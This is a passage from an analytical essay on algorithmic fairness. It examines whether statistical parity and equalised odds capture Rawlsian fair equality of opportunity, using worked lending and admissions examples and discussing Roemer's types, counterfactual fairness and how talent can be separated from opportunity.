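They had two objections to parity. First, a lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy parity by accepting the same percentage of each. This can happen without any ill will if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, whenever the groups' base rates differ. They thought such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since its predictions match what actually happens.

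Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For a lender, this means approving the same share of each group's future repayers, and also the same share of each group's future defaulters. A weaker version drops the condition on defaulters. Hardt and colleagues called it "equal opportunity" because people who would repay a loan have an equal opportunity of getting one.

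A lender can meet either condition without retraining its software. Suppose each group contains 100 people who would repay, and a single cut-off approves 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other. The lender can lower the cut-off for the second group, or raise it for the first, until the numbers match. One cut-off per group is generally enough for the weaker condition, but equalised odds sometimes also requires the lender to decide at random on applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs. How well the lender can do overall is limited by the group whose behaviour the score predicts least accurately, so the lender has a reason to collect better data on that group.

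A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, so the perfectly accurate test in Williams's warrior society does too. This is a sensible result for a measure of discrimination at the point of decision. But it means that the measure called "equal opportunity" in 2016 was closer to the formal rule than to what Rawls added to it.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, which is that their measure is "oblivious", meaning that it uses only the true label, the prediction or score, and the group. To illustrate this, they constructed two imaginary worlds. In the first, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with a bonus or penalty for group membership, which looks like profiling. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Labels, groups and scores have exactly the same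 joint distribution in both worlds, so no test that uses only these three things can tell the two worlds apart. This seriously limits the use of such tests for Rawls's principle, which is concerned with how people came to have their wealth and qualifications.

### The economists' formula

The formula that later linked this work to Rawls came from *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009), a study of French incomes. The paper sorts the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, effort and luck. Circumstances (c) are causes that cannot justify inequality, and effort (e) covers those that can. Luck is acceptable if it is even-handed. For example, one job seeker may happen to hear of a vacancy that another misses, but such chances should not depend on ethnic origin.

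Let F(y | c, e) be the share of people with circumstances c and effort e whose outcome is at most y. Equality of opportunity then requires

F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e), for every effort level e and every pair of circumstances c and c′.

The dot means that the whole distribution of outcomes must match, not only the average. In the example of Ruth, the cleaner's daughter, and Clara, the surgeon's daughter, their mothers' jobs are the circumstances, and talent and willingness together make up e. Their unequal chances of becoming doctors violate the formula.

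Lefranc and colleagues use "effort" as a technical term for whatever a society accepts as a fair source of inequality, and they deliberately leave open what it includes. They introduce the idea with a paraphrase of Rawls that replaces his "same talent, ability and willingness" with "similar effort". Later they explain that their formula expresses fair equality of opportunity only if effort includes talent and ability. If effort includes only choices for which people are responsible, the same formula expresses luck egalitarianism.

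*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) contains a similar template. It defines formal and fair equality of opportunity separately, and notes that fair equality of opportunity needs "massive redistributions" to offset unequal family backgrounds. It then draws a single rule from both, that everyone with the same attribute Y should have an equal opportunity to receive a resource. This is the formal rule if Y is qualification, and it resembles Rawls's if Y is native talent and willingness. The single rule leaves out redistribution because it covers only who receives the resource, not how people acquire the attribute.

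Lefranc and colleagues studied French society as a whole. They used household income between 1979 and 2000 as the outcome and the father's occupation as the circumstance. They had no measure of effort, so they compared the income distributions of people from different origins and tested whether any origin gave an unambiguous advantage. They found that inequality of opportunity had tended to fall. Their model does not include a decision-maker who selects people, and the incomes are the combined result of many institutions.

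### From incomes to predictions

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) used a predictive model in place of the society. They treated the model as the economists' "policy", meaning the arrangement that produces people's outcomes. Features for which people are not accountable, such as race or gender, counted as circumstances, and "effort-based utility", D, replaced effort. D is what a person ought to receive based on the factors for which she is accountable. The paper left the choice of those factors to democratic decision and experts in each domain.

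The outcome they wanted to equalise is the difference between what a person actually gets and what she ought to get:

U = actual utility − D.

If software sets salaries on a scale from 0 to 1, someone who ought to get 0.6 and gets 0.8 has an advantage of 0.2. They chose this difference because models inevitably make mistakes, which help some people and harm others. People with the same D should have the same prospect of being helped or harmed, whatever their group:

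P(U ≤ u | S = s, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | S = s′, D = d), for all groups s and s′ and all values u and d.

They call this Rawlsian equality of opportunity, or R-EOP, and it requires that neither group membership nor the model itself affects D. Everyone in a given comparison has the same D, so even with the subtraction, equalising U among them is the same as equalising what they actually get, which is the economists' formula.

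**Equalised odds** follows from R-EOP in three steps.

1. Let the actual utility be the prediction, Ŷ, so that a person gets 1 if selected and 0 if not. Let effort-based utility be the true label, so D = Y. Then U = Ŷ − Y.
2. Compare only people with the same label y. Among them, U ≤ u exactly when Ŷ ≤ u + y. Since y is the same for all of them, U has the same distribution in every group exactly when Ŷ does.
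3. Ŷ is either 0 or 1, so its distribution is the same in every group exactly when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = s) is. If this holds for both y = 0 and y = 1, the result is equalised odds.

An applicant who would repay a loan has U = 0 if the lender approves it and −1 if the lender refuses. An applicant who would default has U = 1 if approved and 0 if refused. Equalised odds gives would-be repayers the same chance of a loss in every group, and would-be defaulters the same chance of a gain.

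The moral assumption is that D = Y, meaning that people with the same true label are equally accountable for it and ought to receive the same thing. Heidari and colleagues warn that this can easily be wrong, because labels at best reflect current conditions, which past injustice may have tainted. In the warrior society, the assumption would mean holding the undernourished candidates accountable for their weakness.

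**Statistical parity** needs a different assumption. Ŷ is still the actual utility, but D = 1 for everyone, so U is 0 for people who are selected and −1 for those who are not. Conditioning on D then removes nobody from the comparison, so R-EOP requires P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) to be the same for every group, which is statistical parity.

Parity treats all applicants as equally entitled to the position. That would suit sharing out something to which everyone has the same claim, but Rawls accepts unequal prospects between people who differ in talent or willingness to use it. Parity has the form of the economists' formula but leaves out Rawls's view of what may justify inequality. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that parity can also be understood as equality of outcomes.

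Their example of statistical parity does not quite fit that measure. They suppose that all patients are entitled to proper care, and that an invasive examination benefits people who have a disease and harms people who don't. A patient then benefits from a correct decision, whether or not she gets the examination. Equalising that benefit across groups means equalising the rate of correct decisions, a different measure called equal accuracy. They derive equal accuracy separately and criticise it for treating a mistake that helps someone the same as a mistake that harms her.

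Heidari and colleagues also include a fourth measure, predictive value parity, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group has a true label of 1. They derive it from luck egalitarianism by assuming that people are accountable for their predicted risk. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they took, even if they were lucky enough to avoid an accident. In general, no selector can satisfy both this measure and equalised odds, a result that many researchers had found troubling. Heidari and colleagues reply that the two measures rest on different moral assumptions, and usually at most one of these fits a given case, so there is often no reason to want both.

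### Years of education as effort

To show how Rawls differs from the luck egalitarians, Heidari and colleagues describe four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have 5 years of education, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. The example treats gender as circumstance and years of education as effort. On their account, Rawls's principle requires Alice and Bob to have the same employment prospects. The luck egalitarian version ranks applicants within their own gender, so it requires Alice and Ben to have the same prospects, because each is the more educated applicant of their gender.

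This is a poor illustration of Rawls, because he wanted education itself to be equally accessible to people of similar talent and motivation. Suppose Anna is as talented and willing as Ben but left education four years earlier because her family saw no point in schooling a girl. Under a version of Rawls's principle that covers gender, the gap in their education would be unfair. If years of education count as effort, the gap becomes a legitimate reason to prefer Ben. An employer who treats Alice and Bob alike because they have equal education is following the formal rule.

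The example also conflicts with the mathematics around it. Heidari and colleagues write that the Rawlsian version requires effort to be inherent to individuals and unaffected by their circumstances, and they add in a footnote that e includes talent, ability and ambition. Both statements are much closer to Rawls than the example is. *RAWLSNET* (2021) also treats talent as innate potential.

### The rule in words

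Arif Khan and colleagues gave the clearest statement of the competition reading in their 2021 paper. They sum up Rawls's view as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". But an automated system is usually applied to people too late to provide developmental opportunities. They report that researchers in fair machine learning have therefore reinterpreted the principle as a rule for competitions, which must measure candidates on their talents and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect unequal developmental opportunities before the competition.

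This instruction concerns what the selector should look for, whereas statistical parity and equalised odds constrain only the resulting numbers. Even so, Arif Khan and colleagues name these two measures as popular ways to encode Rawls's principle. The pairing is odd because Hardt and colleagues had proposed equalised odds as a replacement for parity, which they considered seriously flawed.

The premise that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups connects the instruction to the measures. If 30 per cent of every group is highly talented and motivated, and selectors judge people only on talent and motivation, then every group should succeed at the same rate. So statistical parity follows from the competition reading and the premise together.

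The argument does not work in reverse, because equal success rates can also result from choosing people at random, or from judging one group carefully and the other carelessly. When the true label is current qualification, the premise doesn't help to justify equalised odds either, because equal success rates don't imply equal error rates. If the label were native talent and willingness, equalised odds would compare equally talented and willing people directly, without needing the premise. But lenders and employers record repayments and performance, which depend on developed abilities.

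In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) repeat the competition reading for a wider audience of engineers. They mention motivation when they set out Rawls's principle and the premise, but their shorter version of the reading drops his willingness clause, so the competition measures only "talent".

Carey and Wu add that the premise of equal talent often fails in practice. But they then discuss people's unequal chances to develop qualifications. Those chances are a reason to expect unequal developed ability, but they don't show whether native talent is equal. The other half of the premise, equal motivation, is more doubtful, because whole groups can lack an ambition for the same kind of reason as Fishkin's girl in Florida.

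The premise can also fail because applicants differ from the populations they come from. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same mix of talent and motivation, but half the people in the rich one apply to a university and only the most determined tenth in the poor one do. The poor applicants will then be more motivated on average. If the university judges applicants on talent and motivation, the poor applicants should have a higher success rate than the rich ones, and requiring equal rates would hold them back.

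### Two hundred applicants

A hypothetical example shows what the measures do when the premise is true. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all equally willing, and 50 in each group have native talent for the job. Group A had better schools, so more of its members are qualified, including some without much native talent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Talented and qualified | 40 | 20 |
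| Talented but not qualified | 10 | 30 |
| Qualified but not talented | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 50 |

There are 70 places, and the true label Y is 1 for anyone who is qualified now. If a perfect predictor of qualification is used to fill them, all 50 qualified people from A and all 20 from B get a place. Equalised odds holds, since every qualified person succeeds and every unqualified person fails in both groups. But people who are equally talented and equally willing have very different prospects in the two groups. In A, 40 of the 50 talented people get a place (80 per cent), compared with 20 of the 50 in B (40 per cent).

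Statistical parity instead requires 35 places for each group. If the selector takes qualified people first and breaks ties at random, 35 of the 50 qualified people in A get places. On average, 28 of those 35 are talented, so talented people in A have a 56 per cent chance of a place. In B, all 20 qualified people get places, and the other 15 places go at random to the 80 unqualified people, 30 of whom are talented. The random draw adds 5.625 talented people on average, bringing the total to 25.625 out of 50, or 51.25 per cent.

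Parity has narrowed the gap among talented people from 40 percentage points to less than 5. But it also gives places to 15 unqualified people, while 15 qualified people in A go without. Parity violates equalised odds too, because a qualified person now has a 70 per cent chance of a place in A and a 100 per cent chance in B.

The table below adds two other ways of filling the places. The first follows the competition reading literally by drawing at random from the talented applicants, whether or not they are qualified. The second is a lottery among all 200 applicants. The figures are averages.

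| Selection | Talented in A | Talented in B | Untalented in A | Untalented in B | Unqualified appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the qualified | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Parity, qualified first | 56% | 51.25% | 14% | 18.75% | 15 |
| Talent only | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 28 |
| Lottery | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 45.5 |

Selecting on talent alone gives equally talented people the same chance and satisfies parity. But it violates equalised odds, because a qualified person would have a 56 per cent chance in A and a 70 per cent chance in B. So a selector who follows the competition reading exactly fails one of the two measures that supposedly encode it.

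The conflict between the two measures is general. A group's selection rate is

base rate × (share of the qualified selected) + (1 − base rate) × (share of the unqualified selected).

Equalised odds requires selecting the same share of qualified people in both groups, and the same share of unqualified people. If 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other are qualified, the groups' selection rates then differ by 0.3 times the gap between those two shares. Parity requires equal selection rates, so a selector can meet both conditions only by giving qualified people no better chance than unqualified people. A lottery does this, and it even gives equally talented people equal prospects. But *Measuring the right thing* (2025) comments that hiring by lottery may satisfy parity and still "feels far from fair". A lottery also breaks the formal rule, which Rawls kept.

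Rawls would start by making B's schools as good as A's. Each group would then have 40 talented and 10 untalented people who were qualified. A selector choosing 70 of these 100 at random would appoint only qualified people and satisfy both parity and equalised odds. A talented person in either group would have a 56 per cent chance of being appointed.

### The dispute over the mapping

In their 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues agreed with Heidari's group that equality of opportunity was the right principle for the field, but objected to reducing moral reasoning to mathematical proofs. They thought the proofs hid the moral views that engineers need to be able to state. By 2022 they had also found "critical mistakes" in the Heidari group's framework and rejected its claim that statistical parity, equalised odds and equal accuracy are versions of Rawls's principle.

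Their main reason is that the framework turns Rawls's principle into a test of a single decision. A file of labels and predictions contains no information about developmental opportunities or lifetime prospects. Reversing their classification of the year before, they assigned equalised odds instead to "formal-plus" equality of opportunity, Fishkin's name for a formal rule that also corrects tests that misjudge some groups. The new classification fits the example of the 200 applicants better, since the selection there satisfied equalised odds and was accurate for both groups but left the effects of unequal schooling in place.

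A second complaint concerns the "absolute" view of effort, on which one can compare two people's effort directly without adjusting for their backgrounds. Heidari and colleagues had treated this view as the defining feature of the Rawlsian version. Arif Khan and colleagues call this a misconception and say that even the economists did not describe Rawls that way. They are right about the economists, since Lefranc and colleagues present their formula as compatible with both an absolute and a relative view. But Rawls's sentence compares people at "the same level of talent and ability", which sounds like an absolute comparison. The mistake was to use years of education as a measure of that level.

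Both derivations are mathematically valid. They show that equalised odds and statistical parity have the form of the economists' formula under stated assumptions about what people ought to receive. Heidari and colleagues acknowledged that these assumptions were moral and needed checking in each case. But the derivations don't support the label "Rawlsian", because Rawls meant neither current qualification nor a constant by talent and willingness.

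Arif Khan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to apply Rawls's principles, which regulate institutions, to single decisions, but they propose their own interpretation. A university would estimate applicants' native talent by adjusting for background, and admit equally talented applicants from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. It would then give the disadvantaged students tutoring and scholarships, so that they have the same prospects as the others in the next competition. This is closer to Rawls than a rule about error rates, because it provides some developmental opportunity. It also requires the university to do more than follow a rule about whom to admit.

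### How later work cites the translation

The 2022 objections have not settled how researchers use the term. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes equal opportunity as an egalitarian ideal, which supporters pursue through policies such as progressive taxation and social safety nets, and says the concept "has been translated into computable metrics with the same name", citing Hardt and colleagues (2016). A doctoral thesis by Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, includes a paper with a similar account, which credits Hardt and colleagues with translating equal opportunity into true positive rates (the share of people with Y = 1 whom the software selects) and Heidari and colleagues with the moral framework behind this. The passage does not mention the rejection of that framework.

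*Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) cites the same 2016 paper for almost the opposite idea. It uses "equality of opportunity" as another name for formal equality, which means treating people equally regardless of their circumstances, and classes attention to unequal starting positions as equality of outcome. One example of the latter is ARMMAN, a maternal health organisation that first phones the mothers who engage least with its programme, to equalise engagement across groups. In Rawls's theory, however, correcting for unequal starting positions is a central part of equality of opportunity.

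*Measuring the right thing* takes a more careful approach and recommends assessing Rawls's principle with causal metrics, which measure whether a person's socio-economic status affects her chances of getting a position. It also warns that statistical metrics applied to an AI system miss much of what the principle requires, such as extra support for underprivileged groups and suitable education.

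## Whether talent can be separated from opportunity

A selector who follows the competition reading has to judge applicants on their talent and motivation, but an application file records neither. It contains grades, test scores and past jobs, all of which depend partly on the opportunities each applicant has had. The selector therefore needs a way to infer talent from scores. The three main proposals are to add points to a disadvantaged group's scores, to rank people only against others from similar backgrounds, and to estimate the score a person would have had in another group.

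### Adding points

Suppose a test score equals talent multiplied by schooling, and two groups have the same mix of talent. Aisha and Adam, in group A, went to good schools, so their schooling counts as 1. Bella and Brian, in group B, went to poor schools, so theirs counts as 0.5. The selector sees only each person's score and group.

| | Talent | Schooling | Score | Score after adding 4 to group B | Rank within group |
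|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha (A) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1st |
| Adam (A) | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2nd |
| Bella (B) | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 1st |
| Brian (B) | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 2nd |

Group A averages 8 and group B averages 4, so a selector might add 4 points to every score in B. This would correct Bella's score too little and Brian's too much, because poor schooling lowered hers by 5 points and his by only 3. She would get 9 instead of 10, and he would get 7 instead of 6. Whenever bad schools lower scores in proportion to talent, this method undercorrects the scores of the most talented people in the disadvantaged group. The error can also change who wins. If another member of group A applied with a talent of 9.5, and the selector kept the correction at 4, he would beat Bella, whose talent is 10.

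Doubling the scores in group B would recover both talents exactly, but the selector would have to know that schooling multiplies talent. If poor schooling instead took 4 points off each score in group B, adding 4 would be right, and Bella's and Brian's talents would be 9 and 7. The four scores are consistent with both explanations, so the selector cannot tell from them which correction is right.

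A more modest adjustment is easier to check. In their 2022 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues describe Fishkin's proposal to give "compensatory bonus points" to groups whose future performance a test underestimates. A university can check for this by comparing the later performance of students from different groups who entered with the same score. If Bella gets in with a 5 and then performs like any other student with a 5, she has no claim to this kind of bonus. Under the competition reading, the university would still credit her with the 10 she would have scored after good schooling, but it could not tell from her later grades whether that estimate was right.

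### Ranking people within a type

John Roemer's method divides the population into types, each made up of people with roughly the same circumstances, and ranks each person only against others of the same type. This avoids estimating the size of anyone's disadvantage. Someone who does better than 60 per cent of her type is at its 60th centile. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, treats people at the same centile of different types as having made the same effort.

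Roemer's essay in Boston Review illustrates this with smoking. Suppose that half of 60-year-old white female college professors have smoked for less than 8 years, and that half of 60-year-old Black male steelworkers have smoked for less than 30. Roemer considers a professor who smoked for 8 years and a steelworker who smoked for 30 equally responsible. Nobody chose the smoking habits of their whole type, so he attributes the difference between the two medians to circumstances, and only a person's position within their type to their own choices.

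In the example of the four applicants, Aisha and Bella each come first in their group, and Adam and Brian each come second. This ranking recovers the true order without any knowledge of how schooling affects scores, provided that more talent leads to a higher score within each group. But it also depends on two facts that are guaranteed in the example but not in real life.

The first is that both groups have the same talents. If the talents in B were 8 and 4, the scores would be 4 and 2 and the ranks would not change, so a talent of 8 would count as equal to Aisha's 10. The groups' talents could easily differ by chance when there are few applicants, or because the most talented people in B had applied elsewhere.

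The second is that everyone in a group had the same schooling. Suppose Brian's parents hire a tutor who raises his schooling from 0.5 to 1. He then scores 6, beats Bella's 5 and comes first in group B because of the tutor, even though Bella has more talent. Roemer warns that if types are too coarse, the method attributes to effort achievements that come from unmeasured circumstances.

Making the types finer, for example by separating people who had tutors from those who did not, is the natural remedy, but it leaves fewer people to compare within each type. Bella and Brian would each be the only member of their type, and so each would come first in it. Roemer's illustration divides people by family income and IQ, with four levels each, and by sex, race, and rural or urban background, with two values each, which makes 128 types. A population of about a million would have around 8,000 people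 in each type, enough to rank. A university with 5,000 applicants would have an average of 39, and some types would probably be almost empty.

Roemer thinks Sweden's population register could support more than a thousand types. He wants such data to measure how much of a country's inequality comes from circumstances. If the data omit some circumstances, the estimate is too low, but it is still useful as a minimum. When an admissions office omits a circumstance, however, a particular person loses a place.

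### Two people in first place

If there is only one place, the selector still has to choose between Aisha and Bella. Arif Khan and colleagues (2021) call this the "apples and oranges problem". Ranking identifies the best apple and the best orange, but not which of the two to take. Choosing the higher score would favour Aisha because of her schooling, which the ranking was supposed to set aside. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either candidate, though a lottery would treat them equally.

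The problem is less serious in Roemer's own examples, which are mostly about taxes and public spending. In the smoking case, he wants society to pay the same share of medical costs for the median professor and the median steelworker. He admits that no policy can treat types alike at every centile at once. A government can at least approximate this by spreading money among the types, but a selector has to give a university place to either Aisha or Bella.

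Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that a university could rank applicants against others with the same circumstances and admit the top candidates from each group. The university must still decide how many to take from each. If it takes everyone above the 80th percentile of each group, it selects 20 per cent of every group, which is statistical parity. Ranking also determines who fills each group's places, which parity alone does not. But selecting the same share of each group still depends on the premise that the groups are equally talented and motivated.

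It is also unclear whether a high rank reflects talent or effort. Roemer (2002) wants people's final condition to depend, as far as possible, only on their effort. In the *Boston Review* essay, he therefore includes natural intelligence in a possible list of circumstances that affect education. Ranking people within types of equal intelligence removes the effect of intelligence, whereas Rawls allows talent to affect people's prospects. A selector who wants to follow Rawls must therefore define types by class and leave talent out. A high rank will then reflect some mixture of talent, effort, luck and unmeasured advantages. In an admissions example, Arif Khan and colleagues (2022) treat the same centile as a measure of effort for luck egalitarians and as a measure of talent for Rawls, but the centile alone cannot support both interpretations.

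### Estimating the score in another group

The third method comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), in which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. They wrote this as

P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s), for every outcome y and every other group s′.

Here, Ŷ(S←s′) is the prediction the person would have received if her group had been s′. The calculation holds fixed her background factors, which are the causes of her features that her group does not affect. Talent is one of these factors in the example of the four applicants.

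For Bella, the calculation has three steps.

1. Infer her talent from her score and schooling: 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10.
2. Change her group to A, which changes her schooling to 1.
3. Calculate her new score: 10 × 1 = 10.

The same steps give Brian 6, so the method is right about both of them, but only because the selector knows the formula. If the selector wrongly believed that poor schooling takes 4 points off every score, the same steps would give 9 and 7. The method has an advantage over adding points because it makes its assumptions explicit, but the selector still cannot tell from the scores which assumption is true.

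Kusner and colleagues tried the method on data about American law students. In one version, they assumed that race, sex and a hidden variable called "knowledge" all affect a student's earlier grades, entrance test score and first-year law school grades. They then predicted first-year grades from the estimated knowledge alone. They also assumed that race and sex do not affect knowledge itself, which simplifies the calculation. But people acquire knowledge partly at school, so it probably depends on earlier opportunity.

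*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Silvia Chiappa, 2019) made the method more flexible by letting a modeller mark some causal routes as acceptable and correct only for the others. Someone who accepts the formal rule could then accept the route from class through schooling to real skill, while someone who holds the competition reading would correct for it. The method can implement either choice, so the modeller needs some other basis for deciding between them.

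Researchers also disagree about how much the method adds to statistical parity. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness is "basically demographic parity" (another name for statistical parity). Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied in 2024 that it is not. The two standards differ in the case of the four applicants. A selector who took Aisha from group A and Brian from group B would satisfy parity, but Bella could fairly complain that she would have got a place if she had belonged to group A.

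### Native and developed talent

All three methods assume that each person has a definite amount of talent, which schooling then raises or lowers. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity explains why this talent is hard to define. Social class has already influenced developed talent, so rewarding that talent also rewards class. Native talent may be impossible to measure, and it is not what normally makes someone qualified.

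The entry's example is a tall, well-coordinated and exceptionally athletic person who has never played basketball. She may have more native talent for the game than anyone on the team, but she is hardly better qualified to join it than a less gifted player who has trained for years. The entry also cites Elizabeth Anderson (2004), who doubts that "native talent" refers to anything of much social significance. A team has more reason to care how well people play, or will play after some coaching, than how well they would have played if they had started at six.

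Class may affect even native abilities, meaning those a person has before any schooling or upbringing. A child's abilities at birth may depend, for example, on whether the mother could afford adequate food during pregnancy. The selector would have to either correct for this effect, which means giving up the idea that birth separates talent from opportunity, or allow some effects of class to count as talent.

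The entry also describes a hypothetical society in which people marry only within their class, and one class has more of some inherited talent than another. Children's prospects then differ by class even if every child receives the same education. This example shows what can go wrong when a selector treats every gap between groups as a result of unequal opportunity. Adding the average gap, or ranking within classes, would remove the difference in native talent along with any difference in schooling. The selector lacks the independent evidence about native talent needed to determine how much of the gap to remove.

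These difficulties matter less for Rawls's original principle than for the competition reading, which requires a judgement about each applicant. A government can see that children from poor areas have worse schools, and improve those schools, without knowing how talented each child is. It needs some assumption about how talent is distributed to judge whether it has done enough, but it doesn't have to score each citizen's talent.

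### When talent depends on the school

Fishkin's objection is more radical. He denies that talents are truly natural, or that genes and environment make separable contributions to a person (Albertsen, 2015, *Joseph Fishkin*, a review of *Bottlenecks*). He thinks people develop through a long series of interactions, in which their abilities affect how they use opportunities, which then change their abilities.

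An example shows why this would defeat all three methods. Suppose Carl scores 10 and Dina scores 6 if they learn in large classes, but Carl scores 11 and Dina 14 if they learn in small ones. Carl is more talented if they are compared in large classes, and Dina is if they are compared in small ones. The formula of talent times schooling excludes such cases, because under it people rank in the same order whatever school they attend. A selector could still estimate how Dina would have done in small classes, but to call the result her talent, the selector would have to explain why small classes are the right standard.

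The frequency of such reversals is an empirical question and probably varies between activities. If they are rare, a single scale of talent may be a reasonable approximation. Steven Durlauf, the economist who interviewed Fishkin for the Stone Center podcast, suggested that a person's potential is probably a vector (a list of several quantities), which test scores reduce to simple numbers. On this view, Carl and Dina can have different strengths, but a selector cannot rank them without first deciding how much each strength matters.

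Albertsen thinks luck egalitarians could accept Fishkin's account of human development. If genuine effort independent of circumstances does not exist, they can ask what justice requires in a world without genuine choice, which might mean accepting fewer inequalities. This is a good reply for a theory of how a whole society should share its benefits. It does not help a selector with one place to fill, because on the competition reading some difference between applicants must remain after the effects of opportunity are removed, or the selector has no basis for choosing.

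### The child of circus acrobats

Even when talent and schooling are separate quantities, it may be impossible to say how much of a result comes from each. Suppose Aisha, who has more talent and better schooling than Brian, scores 10 and Brian scores 3. If we first raise Brian's talent to Aisha's level, his score goes from 3 to 5, and matching her schooling then adds 5 more. If we improve his schooling first, his score goes from 3 to 6, and the extra talent then adds 4. Talent therefore accounts for either 2 or 4 of the 7 points between them, depending on which we change first, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either order.

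In this example, talent and schooling don't affect each other. In real life they often do, as Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate with a child who grows up in a circus family. She is lucky that her family can teach her acrobatics, but she also has a gift for it and practises hard. Her family notices and helps her more, and she practises more in response. After ten years she is a superb acrobat. Her success is due both to her birth, because almost no other family could have taught her, and to her own work, because a lazy child in the same family would have failed.

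A selector might compare her with other circus children. This would remove the advantage they all share, but not the extra help she received because she showed promise. If the selector counts that help as a circumstance, she loses credit for an opportunity that her own practice brought about, but if it counts as effort, she gets credit for having parents who were able and willing to respond. After ten years of practice and extra help, her skill doesn't divide into earned and unearned parts.

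Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that we should often stop trying to separate talent from opportunity. They see nothing inherently wrong with acrobats raising acrobats or farmers raising farmers. They think separating effort from circumstance is clearly necessary only when birth affects access to a broad range of desirable positions. This is sensible for the circus, where little else depends on who becomes an acrobat. It is less helpful for university admissions, because universities control access to many good jobs and well-educated parents encourage promising children much as acrobats do.

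### Willingness

Motivation is no easier to separate from circumstances than talent is. The acrobats' daughter practised more because her family praised and taught her, so even a perfect record of her hours of practice would partly measure her family's influence.

Durlauf told Fishkin about a professor of public health who grew up on a Native American reservation and did well in biochemistry as a student at Arizona State University. When one of his teachers there suggested medical school, he answered, "I didn't know Indians can be doctors". The teacher introduced him to a Native American physician, and he went on to earn a medical degree and a doctorate. Before that conversation, he would have scored zero on an accurate measure of motivation to become a doctor. He lacked information and an example, which another student might have got from a parent. This is one anecdote, but it strengthens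 Fishkin's point about the girl in Florida who never thought of skiing, because the student's ambition followed once someone supplied the missing opportunity.

A selector could try to measure a native disposition to make an effort, but this has the same problems as measuring native talent. Roemer instead judges effort by a person's rank within their type. He compares Jack, whose type is white men from advantaged backgrounds, with Jill, whose type is disadvantaged black women. If both are at the 60th centile of income for their type, he considers their efforts equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying. This makes sense only if a causal theory can explain why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study.

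Roemer also considers a boy whose parents have only a primary education and whose home contains no books. The boy comes to believe that education will not make his life better, and he regards this belief as part of who he is. As Roemer reads the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the boy is responsible for his resulting low income because he identifies with his preferences. Roemer would compensate the boy because he had no control over how those preferences formed. On either view, a selector cannot simply read the boy's low motivation from an application, because Dworkin's view depends on the boy's attitude to his own preferences and Roemer's depends on what society thinks he could control.

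### Who chooses the types

Roemer can reply to the circus example that nobody has to divide an acrobat's skill into effort and circumstance. Society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible and sorts people into types by those circumstances. Any remaining difference within a type is, by definition, due to effort. In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer (2009) adds that we do not need to solve the problem of free will before adopting equal-opportunity policies.

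Roemer's proposal replaces a problem about human nature with a public decision about which circumstances to list. He calls it "political" rather than "metaphysical", and expects an individualistic society like the United States to list fewer circumstances than a social democracy like Sweden. So if two countries had identical applicants, the same person could rank high in one and low in the other only because the lists differed. That is acceptable if the ranking is meant to express a society's view of responsibility, but it makes the ranking a poor measure of the applicant's talent.

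The list can also change as knowledge improves. Once scientists can measure people's susceptibility to nicotine addiction, Roemer would add it to the circumstances that affect smoking, and biology would explain some of what had been attributed to weak will. But when a collaborator proposed using brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries, he strongly objected, because every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it. He would excuse someone on such evidence only if he also had a causal theory of the action.

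Roemer thinks people are not responsible for anything they do before an age of moral consent, which might be 16. In his view, if researchers had a complete biography of someone up to that age, they should treat all of it as a circumstance. But no two complete biographies are the same, so each young person would be the only member of her type, with nobody to rank her against. A university that selects 18-year-olds would get most of its evidence of talent and motivation from years that Roemer attributes entirely to circumstances.

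Jenkins argues that Roemer's comparisons, both within types and between them, fail to measure responsible action. Among other things, he objects that the model compares effort across people in radically unequal circumstances as if this were unproblematic. In a 2024 paper, Roemer replies that critics of this kind hold social science to the standard of an ideal theory. He says philosophers like to construct cases in which the method counts the effect of a missing circumstance as a lack of effort, but policymakers deal with statistics and "want to get things approximately right".

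This answer is convincing for Roemer's main purpose, because a tax policy based on incomplete types can still help most disadvantaged people even if it misjudges some. Selectors also work with imperfect predictions, so an occasional error does not rule out ranking applicants by type. But a selector who predicts exam results can improve the predictions by later comparing them with the actual results. Nobody can check an estimate of pure talent or effort this way, so a selector cannot know whether the ranking is even approximately right.

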